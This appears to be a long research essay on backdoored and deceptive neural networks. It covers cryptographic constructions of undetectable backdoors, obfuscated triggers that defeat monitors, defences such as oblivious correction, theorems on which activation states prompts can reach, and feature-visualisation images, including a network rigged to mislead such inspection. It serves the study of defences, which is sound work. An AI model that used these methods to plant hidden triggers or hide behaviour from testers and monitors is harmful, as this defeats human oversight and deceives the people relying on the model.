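These networks rely on digital signatures, which let people confirm who wrote a message without being able to imitate the author. The author generates two linked keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. She computes a signature, which is a string of bits, from a message and the signing key. Anyone with the verification key can run a procedure that accepts or rejects a message and its signature. In a secure scheme, nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a pair that the procedure accepts, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

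Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, put the verification procedure inside a classifier. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company trains an honest classifier h. It then treats each application as having three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and n bits σ that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amounts. The classifier it delivers works as follows:

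- if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), output the answer that y names;
- otherwise, output h(w, y, σ).

To get an application approved, the company sets y to "approve", signs (w, y) and tells the applicant to write the signature into the last digits. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The weights contain only the verification key, which doesn't help anyone sign. If the network stored a password instead, anyone who read the weights could find and use it.

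The theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored version whose classifiers no efficient tester can distinguish from honest ones if the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Seeing examples of triggered inputs also doesn't help anyone make new ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, which sets the length of the keys. The backdoored and honest classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who finds a difference must have forged a signature. The theorem covers what happens as keys get longer, and confidence in any particular key length comes from the failure of known attacks.

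By the same reasoning, Goldwasser and colleagues point out, even a tester who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Draguns and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024 by compiling cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the resulting backdoor as "unelicitable", meaning that no efficient attacker can trigger it even with the weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the signature version also works in practice for image classifiers, although checking signatures adds considerable computation.

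### What the weights give away

A tester may be able to detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. In the signature construction, Goldwasser and colleagues place a verification circuit beside the classifier and do not try to disguise it. The transformer version is also not fully undetectable to a tester who has the weights.

Editing activations would expose the harmful behaviour directly. Let s be the unit that equals 1 when the signature is valid. The tester submits an ordinary application and sets s to 1, and the network returns the answer specified by y. This test, which relaxed adversarial training would apply to the RSA-2048 model, requires no signature. If the tester doesn't know which unit to change, trying every unit in a layer of 10,000 takes only 10,000 runs.

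A builder can make this harder without more cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt as three copies of itself followed by a majority vote, so that no change to a single weight alters the output. They use this to show that a backdoor can survive further training, because the gradient is zero. But the copies would also defeat a tester who flips one unit at a time, since the two unedited copies outvote the edited one. The tester would have to flip units in at least two copies, and trying every pair of 10,000 units takes about 50 million runs. More copies would raise that number. A tester who recognised the copies could avoid this search by flipping the same unit in all of them.

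Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor with no switch to flip. It uses a random Fourier feature network, which has one hidden layer whose units compute

cos(2π(g · x + b)).

The vector g and the number b are random for each unit, and training adjusts only the output weights. The network's answer is the sign of the weighted sum of the units. An honest builder draws each g from a normal distribution, but a dishonest one chooses a secret vector k and draws each g so that g · k is very close to a half-integer such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding k to any input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which flips the sign of every hidden unit and therefore of the answer.

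No efficient tester can detect this backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that at least one of two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a direction with few non-zero entries along which random data vary unusually much. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the cosine version in working code.

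The stronger guarantee has a drawback for the builder, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the two and obtain k. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also notes that the result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, so everyone knows what an honest network should look like. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a version for deeper networks under a stricter definition, in which honest and backdoored networks are so statistically similar that unlimited computing power would not help tell them apart.

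Editing the hidden layer doesn't help a tester detect the cosine backdoor. Multiplying all the hidden activations by −1 flips the answer in both a backdoored network and an honest one, because reversing the sign of every term reverses the sign of the sum. A standard that requires a network to be safe in every internal state would therefore reject both. The difference is that the builder of the backdoored network knows a small change to the input that produces the reversed state, and the tester has no efficient way to find out whether the builder knows one.

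### When nobody can tell whether a state is reachable

A different check makes the problem starker because the tester can see every part of it. It uses a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose the network reads a 128-bit string t from its input and misbehaves if G(t) equals r, a 256-bit string stored in the weights.

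To make a live check, the builder picks a seed and sets r to the output of G on that seed, so anyone who knows the seed can trigger the network. To make a dead check, the builder picks r at random. There are only 2^128 seeds for 2^256 possible strings, so the chance that some seed produces r is at most 1 in 2^128, and almost certainly no input passes.

A tester who flips the switch after the check sees the same misbehaviour in both networks. Some input produces the bad state in the network with the live check, while almost certainly no input does in the network with the dead one, but telling the two networks apart would break the generator. Counting only reachable states therefore gives opposite verdicts on two networks that only the builder can distinguish. Even with full access to the weights and a complete understanding of what each component does, the tester could not determine which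 verdict is right.

Requiring safety over all internal states rejects both networks. Rejecting the one with the dead check is a false alarm, but it does little harm, because no useful ability depends on harmful behaviour behind a check that nothing can pass. Rejecting the model that has to predict what a fraudster would say does much more harm. Judging safety by which states can be found gives a less stable answer. Both networks are then safe for an ordinary user, but the one with the live check is unsafe for the builder. If the builder sells the seed or loses it in a data breach, that network becomes unsafe for everyone who gets the seed, even though its weights have not changed.

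*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of check and hides it with indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a circuit into one that computes the same function but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two circuits of equal size agree on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The paper assumes that the developer obfuscates every model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network.

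1. Add a dead check to the circuit before obfuscation. Almost certainly no input passes it, so the function stays the same, and no efficient test can tell the obfuscated result from the obfuscated honest network.
2. Replace the random r with the output of G on a secret seed. No efficient test can detect this change either.

The network with the live check therefore looks just like an honest one, even to someone with all its weights. The full construction also requires a valid signature, so someone who sees one triggered input can't create others. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues propose hiding the trigger in an ordinary-looking prompt using steganography, which conceals one message inside another.

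This kind of obfuscation also defeats activation editing. Any editing procedure that runs in reasonable time is itself an efficient test on the weights. If its results differed noticeably between the backdoored network and the honest one, a tester could use it to distinguish them, which the proof rules out. A tester may well find edits that make the obfuscated network misbehave, but would find them just as often in a network with no backdoor.

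This holds only where networks without backdoors are obfuscated too, because an obfuscated network would stand out among ordinary trained ones. The method is also far from practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls indistinguishability obfuscation impractical, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

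To use a backdoor, a key holder has to send the triggering input, and the defender can inspect it then. With the plain signature backdoor, a monitor could watch the unit s and block any input that turns it on. The defender only has to recognise the bad state when it occurs, which is much easier than finding an input that produces it beforehand.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class that disagrees with f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, sees the function's full description, and must decide which pair it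 received. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look alike.

With unlimited computing power, the best defender errs with a probability roughly proportional to d × ε, up to the one half that comes from guessing. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, d × ε is one in a million. The defender labels small random samples with the suspect function, learns new functions from them, and takes a vote of the new functions on the input in question. Most of the samples miss the backdoor, so the vote usually gives the answer the function would give without it. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the defender flags the input.

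In general this takes exponential time. It is practical for classes of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but polynomial-size circuits are too rich a class to learn this way. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing on such circuits, even when given the triggering input. So obfuscation can hide a bad state from a monitor even while the network is in that state.

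For some simpler functions, a defender can examine how the function reached its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and returns the answer stored at the leaf the input reaches. A uniformly random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a particular leaf 30 tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the total chance of reaching leaves at least that deep is less than one in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs deep leaves, so the defender can reject inputs that reach one.

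It is tempting to do the same with a neural network and reject any input that produces unusual activations. Thomas Read found a formula that shows how this can fail. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, the honest formula is

x4 and x3,

and the backdoored formula is

(((x1 or (x4 and x2)) and x2) or (x4 and x3)) and x3.

They disagree only on the input (1, 1, 1, 0). The pattern extends to any number of inputs, always with a single disagreement. With 40 inputs, the trigger is one of about a trillion possible inputs, yet on a random input every gate still receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight. A monitor that checked gates one at a time would detect nothing unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form reveals a part that is almost never 1, so the defence may be recoverable, but only for someone who can find that form, which is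 much harder for a large network.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to correct a program's errors without detecting anything. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each input on its own is random, so all three results are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this and taking the majority result makes errors very rare, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong.

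*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to models with backdoors. Suppose the correct output is known to be a linear function of the input, and a defender wants the output for the input 4, which may be a trigger. The defender runs the model on 6 and 9 instead. If it returns 13 and 19, the line through those points gives 9 at the input 4, whatever the model would have returned there. In many dimensions, the defender picks two points on a line with the suspect input so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly random. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional wrong outputs. The method doesn't need the weights, and it works against backdoors that no one can detect.

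The wrapper changes which inputs reach the model, much as limiting x to values between 0 and 1 protected the toy network. The model still has the bad state, and someone who queried the model directly could still trigger it.

The method works only if the defender knows what correct answers look like in general. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for outputs close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. Errors also grow, so in the basic linear method with n input dimensions, the model must usually be accurate to within δ/20n for the final answer to be accurate to within δ. There is no comparable rule for deriving an acceptable reply to one prompt from replies to random other prompts, so it is hard to see how the method could protect a chat model.

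Averaging the model's outputs over small random changes to the input requires less structure. The 2022 work on planting backdoors proposed this as a partial defence for cases where the correct answers vary smoothly and the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. The 2024 work is less favourable to this defence, because a malicious builder can corrupt the model's outputs on all inputs near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

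### Would ordinary training build one?

The backdoors discussed so far were all planted deliberately. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive models, and they consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated construction. A simple reason to agree is that gradient descent has no signal for building a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that such a check stays off on all ordinary inputs, so in most natural designs gradient descent doesn't change its weights, which also protects a planted check from removal.

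The argument is weaker for simpler triggers. The RSA-2048 rule needs only a multiplication and a number that anyone can look up, and a model might acquire both for other reasons. Christiano and colleagues also think it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated informally, because its workings are so hard to follow. Interpretability researchers work on this problem. Better tools could overcome informal obfuscation, since there is no proof that a tester must fail against it, but they would not help against cryptographic obfuscation unless they broke its underlying assumptions.

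The positive results do not carry over directly either. In the game, the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would come from its architecture and training data. Defences that relearn the function may also fail, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that, like the one for decision trees, examine how the model reaches its answer, though they say few examples exist.

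The dishonest company can still plant such states deliberately, and it may need to tamper with very little. In the cosine network, it can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would still be deceived unless it also controlled the randomness, for example by supplying the random numbers itself or having several independent servers generate them together.

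A developer who trained the model has a further advantage over a bank that bought it. In Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated construction, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. They suggest that a complete training record, including the data, might help in the same way against a deceptive model. A buyer usually has no such record, so a buyer who searches for triggers and finds none learns little about what the model's maker can do.

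## What theorems say about the states prompts reach

The cryptographic results concern networks designed to hide something. Three theorems about ordinary transformers seem to conflict with each other. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost never lead to the same internal state. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that every output vector has an input that produces it. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost always leads to states that no prompt produces.

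A function is injective if different inputs never give the same output, and surjective if every point in the target space is the output of some input. A function can have either property without the other, or both, so injectivity doesn't rule out surjectivity. The claims that every state has an input and that steered states have none contradict each other only if they use the same definition of an input.

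### Different prompts, different states

Nikolaou and colleagues consider a model whose initial weights come from a normal, uniform or similar distribution and which then trains for any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one over the random initial weights, no two different prompts that fit in the context window give exactly the same vector at their last token. Models that give two prompts the same vector do exist, but the chance of getting one this way is zero.

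A network with one hidden unit shows why. If the unit computes tanh(wx), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function, the inputs 1 and 2 give the same activation only when tanh(w) = tanh(2w). This requires w = 0, and a random weight is almost never exactly 0. If the unit computes ReLU(wx) instead, both inputs give 0 for every negative w, so half of all weights give the two inputs the same activation.

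The difference is that tanh is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning one with no volume. ReLU is not real-analytic, because it is flat on one side of zero and rises on the other. The proof for transformers therefore assumes a smooth activation function such as GELU.

1. Take two prompts and let D be the squared distance between their last-token vectors, as a function of the weights. Attention, normalisation and the MLPs are all real-analytic, so D is too.
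2. Find one setting of the weights for which D is not zero. If the last tokens differ, switch off the layers so that the embeddings alone separate the prompts. If the difference comes earlier, set an attention head to copy it to the last position.
3. D is then zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights almost surely avoid. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all pairs at once.
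4. Except on a set of measure zero, a gradient step bends or stretches the space of possible weights without flattening it. Training therefore has no chance of moving random weights onto the collision set.

Someone could still cause a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in ordinary models. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and counted two states as a collision if they were within one-millionth of each other. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 in the last layer and 0.001 in the first. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

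Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the result from hidden states to output probabilities. Under the same conditions, two different system prompts almost surely give different probabilities over replies, even if the prompts differ only by a stray space. The mere fact that the probabilities differ is therefore no evidence that a user would notice any change in behaviour.

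Injectivity means that each prompt reaches its own state, so there are as many reachable states as prompts. But injectivity doesn't determine whether those states are spread throughout the activation space or packed into a few tiny clusters, and either could be the case.

### An input for every vector

Jiang and Haghtalab's main theorem concerns pre-layer normalisation, a standard design in modern transformers. Each attention or MLP layer first normalises its input vector x, then applies a function f, and then adds the result to the original vector:

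g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the average of a vector's entries, rescales the result to a fixed length, and applies a learned scale and shift. LN(x) therefore stays within a bounded region however large x is. The theorem is that for every continuous f and every target vector y, some x gives g(x) = y.

1. Because f is continuous and LN(x) stays in a bounded region, the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M.
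2. We need x + f(LN(x)) = y, or equivalently x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x). A solution is a fixed point of F, a point that F leaves where it is.
3. The length of F(x) is at most the length of y plus M. So F maps the ball with that radius into itself.
4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point. That point is the required input.

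Suppose x is a single number, the added term always lies between −2 and 2, and the target is 10. At x = 8 the output is at most 10, and at x = 12 it is at least 10, so a continuous function must equal 10 somewhere in between. Brouwer's theorem extends this to many dimensions, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find the point.

The same proof works for whole sequences of vectors and for other normalisation methods with bounded output. A composition of surjective functions is also surjective, so the theorem covers a full stack of transformer layers. It needs no assumption about training, so safety training cannot remove these preimages.

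Jiang and Haghtalab show that without adding the original vector back, softmax attention (the usual kind) is not surjective for a set of weights with positive volume. For these weights, a token's attention to itself falls so fast as its vector grows that its contribution stays bounded. So if the first output vector is small, the second can't be very large.

Plain two-layer MLPs can also fail to reach some outputs. If one output is a positively weighted sum of ReLU units plus a constant, it can never fall below that constant. The set of such weights also has positive volume, but these weights aren't typical. With 1,000 hidden units and each weight independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all the weights for a given output are positive is 1 in 2^1000.

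The theorem doesn't require x to be the embedding of a token. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their results assume direct control over the input embedding, and so do not directly apply to attacks that use prompts. People have this control when they tune a soft prompt, but not when they type text. In a test on GPT-2, Jiang and Haghtalab used gradient descent to find input vectors for 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles and 25 strings of random words. They succeeded every time, taking about ten seconds per token.

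They had to choose each of those sentences in advance. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that an attacker who must specify the whole output learns nothing new from it, and that even the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective. They see more danger in forcing only the opening words of a reply, because the model may then continue with harmful information the attacker did not have, and in robots, where an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause harm. Their theorem for robot control networks allows input vectors of any size, but a real sensor has a limited range, so the theorem doesn't show that a camera could produce the required input.

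### Why steering misses every prompt

For a random steering vector v and a fixed model, Mishra and colleagues' conclusion has a simple proof. There are finitely many prompts, so they produce finitely many states. Adding v to a reachable state r gives another reachable state r′ only if v = r′ − r. There are finitely many such differences, and a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely equals none of them.

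This is compatible with surjectivity, which means that some sequence of input vectors produces a steered state. Prompts are limited to the much smaller set of sequences made of token embeddings, and almost surely none of these produces that state.

In practice, researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations rather than choosing them at random. Adding the difference between two prompts' activations to one prompt's state can produce the other's state, so Mishra and colleagues require at least two prompts in each of the two groups whose average activations define v. They then adapt the injectivity proof by treating the gap between a steered state and a prompt's state as a real-analytic function of the weights and constructing weights that make the gap nonzero.

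Their proof also assumes that the prompts in each group vary in certain ways, including that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a group. They say this is true of all practical sets of prompts, but a chat template breaks the assumption by putting the same tokens at the start of every prompt. The proof can probably be repaired, because subtracting one group's average from the other's tends to cancel whatever the two groups share.

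A further theorem covers a steering vector chosen to make the steered state match another prompt's state at one position. The two states almost surely differ at the next position, so a match at one position is no reason to expect a match across the whole layer.

### Missing a point and coming close to it

Prompts of finite length are countable, meaning that we could list them one by one, so the states they produce miss almost every point in activation space. Some of these states could still come extremely close to each point. Fractions are also countable, and a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as we like.

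With a limited context window, every unreachable state is surrounded by a region that no prompt reaches, but the theorem doesn't establish how large that region is. It therefore applies equally to negligible and large edits, and can't distinguish dangerous states from safe ones.

### Are there enough prompts to fill the space?

A limited context window allows only a finite number of prompts, which may be too few for their states to come close to every activation vector in a region. Suppose an activation vector has 2,048 numbers, and we want every vector in a ball of radius R to lie within R/2 of some prompt's state. A ball with half the radius has 1/2^2048 of the volume, so covering the large ball takes at least 2^2048 prompts, or about 3 × 10^616.

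With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10^618 prompts of 121 tokens, which is more than enough for a tolerance of R/2. That tolerance is loose, and a tighter one requires longer prompts. For R/10, the minimum rises to 10^2048 points, which requires prompts of 401 tokens. For R/1,000, it takes 1,203 tokens.

Counting alone therefore does not rule out that prompts come close to every activation vector, but it doesn't establish it either, because the states may not be spread out. For example, if attention had almost no effect in a model, the last token would almost completely determine the state at its position, and all 10^618 states would fall into 128,256 tight clusters. The states would still all be different, so injectivity would hold, but most of the ball would contain no states.

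Counting gives a stronger result when we compare several positions together, as we should when steering affects a whole prompt. For a request of 20 tokens, the combined state has 40,960 numbers, and covering a ball in that space to within half its radius takes at least 10^12,330 points. Only about 10^102 prompts have 20 tokens, so prompts of the same length as the steered one cannot come close to most combined states.

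Longer prompts might reach every state. If the attacker can put any text before the request, and we compare only the last 20 positions, the counting argument no longer rules out full coverage once the whole prompt reaches 2,414 tokens. In general, full coverage requires at least about 121 tokens of prompt for each position compared.

An attacker also doesn't need to fill the ball. Steering with a single vector shifts every prompt's state by the same amount, so it produces no more states than there are prompts. Whether these shifted states lie near reachable ones depends on the model, and can't be inferred from whether most of the ball is full or empty.

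### Bounds that exclude whole regions

Another of Jiang and Haghtalab's results can exclude some states. The attention layer averages normalised vectors, and the MLP also works on a normalised vector, so each block can change the vector at a position by only a limited amount. Adding these limits over all blocks gives a constant C, and for any prompt of any length, the final vector at each position is within C of the vector that entered there. Jiang and Haghtalab use this bound to show that a model that feeds its own output vector back in as the next input can't produce every pair of consecutive vectors, since the second must be within C of the first.

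The bound also limits which states real prompts can reach. The vector that enters at each position is a token's embedding (plus a position vector in some models), so every reachable state lies within C of one of finitely many points. A steering vector that pushes a state outside all these regions produces a state that no prompt can even approximate. For example, if the entering vectors have length at most 2 and C is 800, no prompt produces a state longer than 802. But adding a steering vector of length 5 could easily leave the state below that limit. C is calculated from the worst case in every block, so it is probably much too large to rule out the edits that researchers use.

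Bhargava and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how much of the prompt the attacker controls. They consider a single attention layer that receives k tokens chosen by the attacker and some fixed tokens, such as a developer's instructions. At one of the fixed tokens, let a be the output the layer would give without the attacker. Let G be the total attention weight on the fixed tokens, before the weights are scaled to add up to one, and U the corresponding weight on the attacker's tokens. If b is the weighted average contribution of the attacker's tokens, the actual output is

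(G a + U b) / (G + U).

Suppose the attacker wants the output to equal y. Then the parts of G a and U b at right angles to y must cancel. If each of the attacker's tokens can have attention weight at most W and contribute a vector of length at most B, then U is at most kW, and the attacker can cancel a sideways part of a no longer than

k × W × B / G.

If the sideways part is longer, y is out of reach. For example, if that part has length 1 and WB/G is 0.02, no attacker with fewer than 50 tokens can produce y. The same limit usually applies to targets that point in almost the same direction as y, so this bound, unlike the steering theorem, excludes whole regions.

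The bound is still far from a guarantee for a language model. It loosens in proportion to k, so it does not constrain a long enough prompt. W grows exponentially with the size of the token vectors and weight matrices, which can make the bound useless in practice. The bound also covers only one attention layer. In a full transformer, the attacker's tokens can change the vectors of later fixed tokens before the next layer reads them, so applying the bound layer by layer does not give a bound for the whole model.

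### What rounding changes

All these theorems treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. If each of 2,048 numbers takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^32,768 possible vectors, or about 10^9,864. There are more possible prompts than this once prompts reach 1,932 tokens, so the map from prompts to a single stored vector can't be injective at that length on a real computer. At least two different prompts must give exactly the same vector at the last position, whatever the weights are.

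Researchers are very unlikely to find two prompts that produce the same state by testing ordinary prompts, and so far they have not. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after reducing the precision of several models' weights to 4 or 8 bits, and the smallest distances between states grew. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama-3 or Qwen models on large sets of prompts, even after rounding the activations themselves to 8 bits. Rounding activations is the more direct test, because a model with lower-precision weights can still produce activations that differ by very small amounts.

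The theorem about steering can also fail for very small edits because of rounding. In a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.001, so adding a billionth to 1 leaves it at 1. If this happens to every entry of the state, the steered state is identical to the original, so the original prompt produces it. Mishra and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover rounding effects. They repeated their experiments on a 4-bit model and still found a clear gap between steered and natural states, as we would expect for edits much larger than the rounding error.

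### The theorem that would settle it

None of these results involves the states that lead to harm. A useful theorem would have to relate the reachable set to B, the set of states, over all positions at a layer, from which the model goes on to behave unacceptably.

Suppose a steering experiment finds a state s in B, and every state within distance ρ of s is also in B. If someone proved that a permitted prompt produces a state within ρ of s, it would follow that users can cause a failure too.

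To prove the model safe, we would need to show that every permitted prompt stays outside all of B, preferably by a margin large enough to absorb rounding. Showing that every prompt stays farther than ρ from s is not enough, because a prompt might reach another part of B. In the toy network with two hidden units, the input x = 2 does so at a state well away from the edited one. For x between 0 and 1, that network stays outside B by a margin of about 0.35. Nobody has proved a comparable result for a large language model and all the prompts it accepts.

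The cryptographic constructions limit how general such a theorem could be. An efficient method that measured the distance from the reachable set to B in every network could be used to distinguish live checks from dead ones, which would break the pseudorandom generator. A practical theorem would therefore have to assume something about trained networks beyond the smooth functions and random initial weights that these proofs rely on.

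## Images optimised to activate chosen neurons

No theorem identifies the dangerous states that a real network's inputs can reach, so researchers have to search for inputs that produce a given state. Images are easier to search than text, because a pixel can become slightly brighter while text changes only by whole tokens. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so there are about 10^362,507 such images. The set is finite, but neighbouring levels are close enough that a search can treat the pixels as continuous.

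### Raising one unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation, a search for the input that gives one chosen unit its highest activation. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on input x. The search fixes the length of x at some value ρ and looks for

x* = the x that makes a(x) largest, subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

The limit on length matters because a unit that computes a weighted sum could otherwise rise forever as the pixel values grew. With weights w, the best input for such a unit is ρw/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the weights. Units in deeper layers have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent:

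1. Start from random pixels.
2. Compute how a small change in each pixel would affect a(x), with the network's weights fixed.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises a(x) fastest.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the training images, and repeat until the activation stops rising.

They tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits or 12-by-12 patches of photographs. A search like this can get stuck on a local peak, but most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar maximum activations. The pattern found for one unit usually did not activate the others strongly.

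They did not restrict pixel values to the range found in the training images, and adding this restriction for the digits gave worse results. Some of their optimised inputs therefore have values that a user could not supply in an ordinary image file, similar to x = 2 in the toy network.

Gradient ascent can raise a unit's activation a lot by combining many tiny changes. Suppose a unit sums all 150,528 pixel values with weights of +1 or −1. Changing every value by 1/255 in a random direction typically moves the sum by about 1.5, while matching the direction of each change to the sign of its weight raises the sum by about 590. Testing only random changes would therefore badly underestimate how high the unit's activation can go.

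### Noise and regularisers

Later researchers applied the method to large image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) generates an artificial image to represent a class. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses GoogLeNet (also known as Inception-V1) and describes searches for images that raise a class score or the activation of a single neuron, a channel (the same feature detector applied across the image) or a whole layer.

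Optimising an image without further constraints produces mostly high-frequency noise to which the network responds strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. Layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions seem to be partly responsible, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

To get images that people can interpret, researchers add a regulariser R, which penalises unnatural images, and maximise

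a(x) − λR(x),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another approach randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. Researchers can also search only among images produced by a second network trained on real pictures. The results then look most like photographs, but it is harder to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the second one.

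A regulariser changes the question of reachability because it favours a smaller set of inputs. An image full of noise is useless for explaining how a classifier recognises dogs, but if users may submit any image file, it still proves that the internal state it produces in the classifier is reachable. An attacker has no reason to make the image look natural unless a person or a filter will inspect it.

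### Activations beyond those of natural images

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that optimised images usually produce substantially larger activations than natural ones. The researchers used this gap to add units to ResNet-50, another image classifier. They paired each existing unit in a layer with a new one whose threshold was based on the highest activation they had recorded on natural images. The new units stayed at zero on natural images, and the classifier's accuracy did not change. Gradient ascent did activate them, so the optimised images for all 512 units in the layer were nearly identical. A component that looks inactive on natural images may therefore still respond to an image that can be saved as a file.

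The size of the gap depends on how the network was trained. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the work on a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. In this network, the two ranges were closer, and some units responded slightly more to a natural image than to the optimised image.

A high activation in one unit also doesn't mean that the rest of the network is in a state that natural images produce. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues optimised images for ten classes in Inception-V1 and compared the activations they produced with those of natural images of the same class. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between natural images of the same class and 0 the similarity between natural images of different classes. Optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their similarity to natural images rose only in the last third.

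The difference might arise because optimised images are unfamiliar to the classifier, so they tested photographs from a dataset that shares no classes with its training data. Except in the last few layers, two of these photographs from the same class still produced much more similar activations than an optimised image and a natural one did.

Optimised images can still help people predict how natural images affect a network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which people used optimised images to choose which of two natural images would strongly activate a feature detector. They chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but did even better with natural examples.

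Because optimised images differ from natural ones, a classifier built into a network could detect them and be used to hide a harmful unit from testers who rely on this method. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart, and it reached 99.49% accuracy on held-out images. They then wired it into Inception-V1 so that a unit responded to feathers in natural images, but optimising an image to activate that unit produced a picture of a doughnut. When they made such changes throughout the last layer, the network's accuracy on natural images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

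### Confident answers to meaningless images

Images that mean nothing to people can also produce extreme outputs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images, which leading classifiers assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence. They found some by gradient ascent and others by an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the score. The evolutionary algorithm needs only the network's outputs, so it can find these images without access to the weights.

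These results show that an output is reachable, but they reveal little about the internal state that produces it. If a classifier has 1,000 classes and 999 of them have equal scores, 99.99% confidence means that the remaining score is about 16 higher. Very different activations in earlier layers can produce that gap. Reaching a particular internal state would require optimising the image for that state directly.

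### One neuron or many together

Even if two units can each reach a high value separately, they may not be able to do so together. In the toy network, for example, no input produces the state (1, 1).

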